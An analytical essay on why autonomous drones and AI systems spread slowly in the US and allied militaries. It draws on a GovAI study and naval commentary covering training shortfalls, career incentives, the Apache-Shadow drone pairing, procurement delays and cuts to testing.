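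*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes American drone courses. The Marine Corps has six, which last between two and 15 days. An Army course launched in 2025 takes three weeks and runs six times a year. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that pilots of small attack drones need about three months before they are even minimally effective.

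The comparison is rough because the Ukrainian estimate may include practice at the front under jamming. The Army course would produce 180 graduates a year if it took 30 students at a time, while Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. American units also train people in other ways, but one short course can't train enough pilots for a force that wants hundreds of thousands of drones.

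### Sailors who no longer go to sea

Australia's naval hydrographers, who survey the seabed, are an early example of how a military career can change. Between 2021 and 2024 their navy retired four survey launches and one of its two larger survey ships. Contractors now do much of the national charting. The navy's specialists increasingly work in small teams that take portable equipment to a beach or reef, as they did in Tonga in 2022. If the navy adopts many autonomous survey vehicles, these specialists will plan missions for several at once, check how software has classified the seabed and manage far more data than a ship used to collect.

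A surveyor in such a team may spend less time at sea, and time at sea has long counted towards pay and standing. Civilian technology companies want the same skills and can often pay more. A navy that keeps its old allowances could therefore train skilled data managers and then lose them to these companies.

However, autonomy has caused little of this so far. The teams mostly use conventional echo sounders on small boats, plus a few underwater vehicles for trying out the technology, and the government cancelled the project that was to provide more advanced systems. The retirement of the ships and the cancellation of the project are documented, but the claim that surveyors are losing their identity as mariners is a forecast, and nobody appears to have studied their views. Hydrographers who miss the ships may not object to the underwater vehicles.

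Bell expects a similar change in the Royal Navy and worries that sailors will look down on colleagues who control vessels from shore and go home after a shift. He suggests badges, call signs and ceremonies to raise their status. He also fears that operators ashore will lose their "sea sense" and may drive a hull too hard into the waves because they can't hear it slamming. He proposes regular days at sea, which seems sensible, although motion sensors and microphones on the hull could supply some of the missing warnings. Bell adds that a vessel with no crew may be maintained carelessly because nobody lives aboard and takes pride in it. Maintenance records and damage per thousand hours at sea could show fairly cheaply whether these vessels are handled too roughly or maintained carelessly.

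*Is Autonomy the End of the Naval Warfare Officer*, a Wavell Room article by an anonymous member of the Royal Navy, describes the opposite threat to status. In it, a teenage able seaman steers a boat from a laptop in a shipping container while a petty officer tows another to its launch site. The article argues that senior officers' skill at handling large warships is losing value and that the useful expertise is moving to junior operators and technicians. Both writers could be right, since the people whose skills matter less may still decide who gets promoted. Neither article contains data, and the anonymous one relies on striking scenes that may not be typical.

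Steckler provides slightly firmer evidence about careers. US Army drone operators are enlisted soldiers who are paid less than helicopter pilots and must still do the menial jobs that go with their rank. Graduates of an Army programme for AI scholars had worse promotion outcomes than the Army at large. The programme may not have caused this, since the scholars may have differed from other soldiers in ways that affected promotion. Even so, ambitious captains who hear about those outcomes have a good reason not to apply, whatever they think of AI.

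It is too early to accept Bell's further suggestion that culture may be a bigger barrier to large uncrewed vessels than technology. According to the Lowy Institute commentary, the practical problems are still unsolved. The ships don't exist yet, so maritime custom can't have kept the Royal Navy from using them. The navy's head, General Jenkins, has already adopted the principle "uncrewed wherever possible; crewed only where necessary" (Royal Navy, 2025). Lower-ranking officers may resist, but Bell's article doesn't show that they have.

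### Apaches, Shadows and the GovAI study

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Autonomous drones are the main example. The study draws on Steckler's service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with officials, company staff, academics and Ukrainian soldiers. It combines documented cases, testimony and professional judgement, so it can't measure how much each obstacle contributes.

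Its best example is the Army's attempt to pair Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones. An earlier pairing of Apaches with other drones in Iraq had gone well. The brigade's commander said that mission success rose from 80% when either worked alone to as much as 95% when they worked together, though this was not a controlled comparison. An Apache pilot who took part felt that he was seeing "the future of warfare".

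From 2014 the Army put Shadow drones and Apache helicopters under one command. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some of the wind and rain an Apache could handle. Its controls were poorly integrated into the cockpit, so busy helicopter crews also had to sort out technical problems. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. A former Shadow operator said infantry units had considered the drone a "valued asset" for surveillance, whereas aviation units saw it as "just a liability".

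The Army had given the Shadow to aviation units whose job it didn't suit, and this explains the pattern better than a general distrust of drones. Apache crews had welcomed drones in Iraq, and infantry units valued the same Shadow that aviation units disliked. Distrust of the Shadow itself did play some part. One company commander said his unit had "more reliable and lethal" alternatives, and he was apparently right.

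The Army nevertheless kept the programme until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Anyone who judged acceptance by official reports would have thought the Shadow was a success. Steckler blames a culture that rewards persistence and gives junior leaders few ways to report that something isn't working. Royal Navy personnel made a related complaint, but theirs was about consultation before systems are released.

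Other delays occurred before operators could accept or reject the systems. The Pentagon's Replicator programme was supposed to deliver several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds. Two officials who worked on it blamed bureaucratic obstacles, and Steckler also blames weak manufacturing. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* and a commentary in War on the Rocks also treat organisation as the harder problem, but they offer more argument than new evidence about operators.

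The two explanations are harder to separate once a system reaches a ship. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship captain postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. A defence official told this to Steckler, who attributes the decision to missing doctrine and training. Someone who thinks distrust is the main barrier could cite the same decision. The captain may also have simply thought it unwise to learn new software during combat.

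Better tests could give a captain firmer grounds for deciding whether to switch on an autonomous system. But in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its testing office's staff cut by nearly 74% and the office's budget by 80%. With less testing, faster approval could put more systems on ships while leaving captains with less reason to use them.

AI software for office work has spread much faster. The Pentagon's generative AI platform reached 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of the defence workforce, in about six months, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). This counts against the idea that service members dislike AI in general. It is little evidence of whether they accept autonomous weapons, because somebody who lets AI summarise a document risks far less than a captain who lets it identify a missile.

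An invented example shows how the barriers combine. A navy orders 100 uncrewed boats, and 40 arrive in the first year. Safety authorities approve 80% of those, trained crews are available for 75% of the approved boats, and commanders are willing to use half of the boats that have crews:

100 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 12

Persuading every commander would double the number of boats in use to 24, while delivering all 100 on time would raise it to 30 even if no more commanders were persuaded. The steps also affect one another, since a commander with a badly trained crew has good reason to leave the boat in harbour.

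For American drones so far, the institutional explanation is better supported, mainly because so many of the drones never arrived or went to the wrong units. Operators' distrust should matter more as deliveries increase. Steckler recommends anonymous channels for service members to report failing systems. Such reports would overrepresent people with complaints, but from them the Army might have learned, before it had spent a decade on the programme, that units were leaving their Shadows at home.
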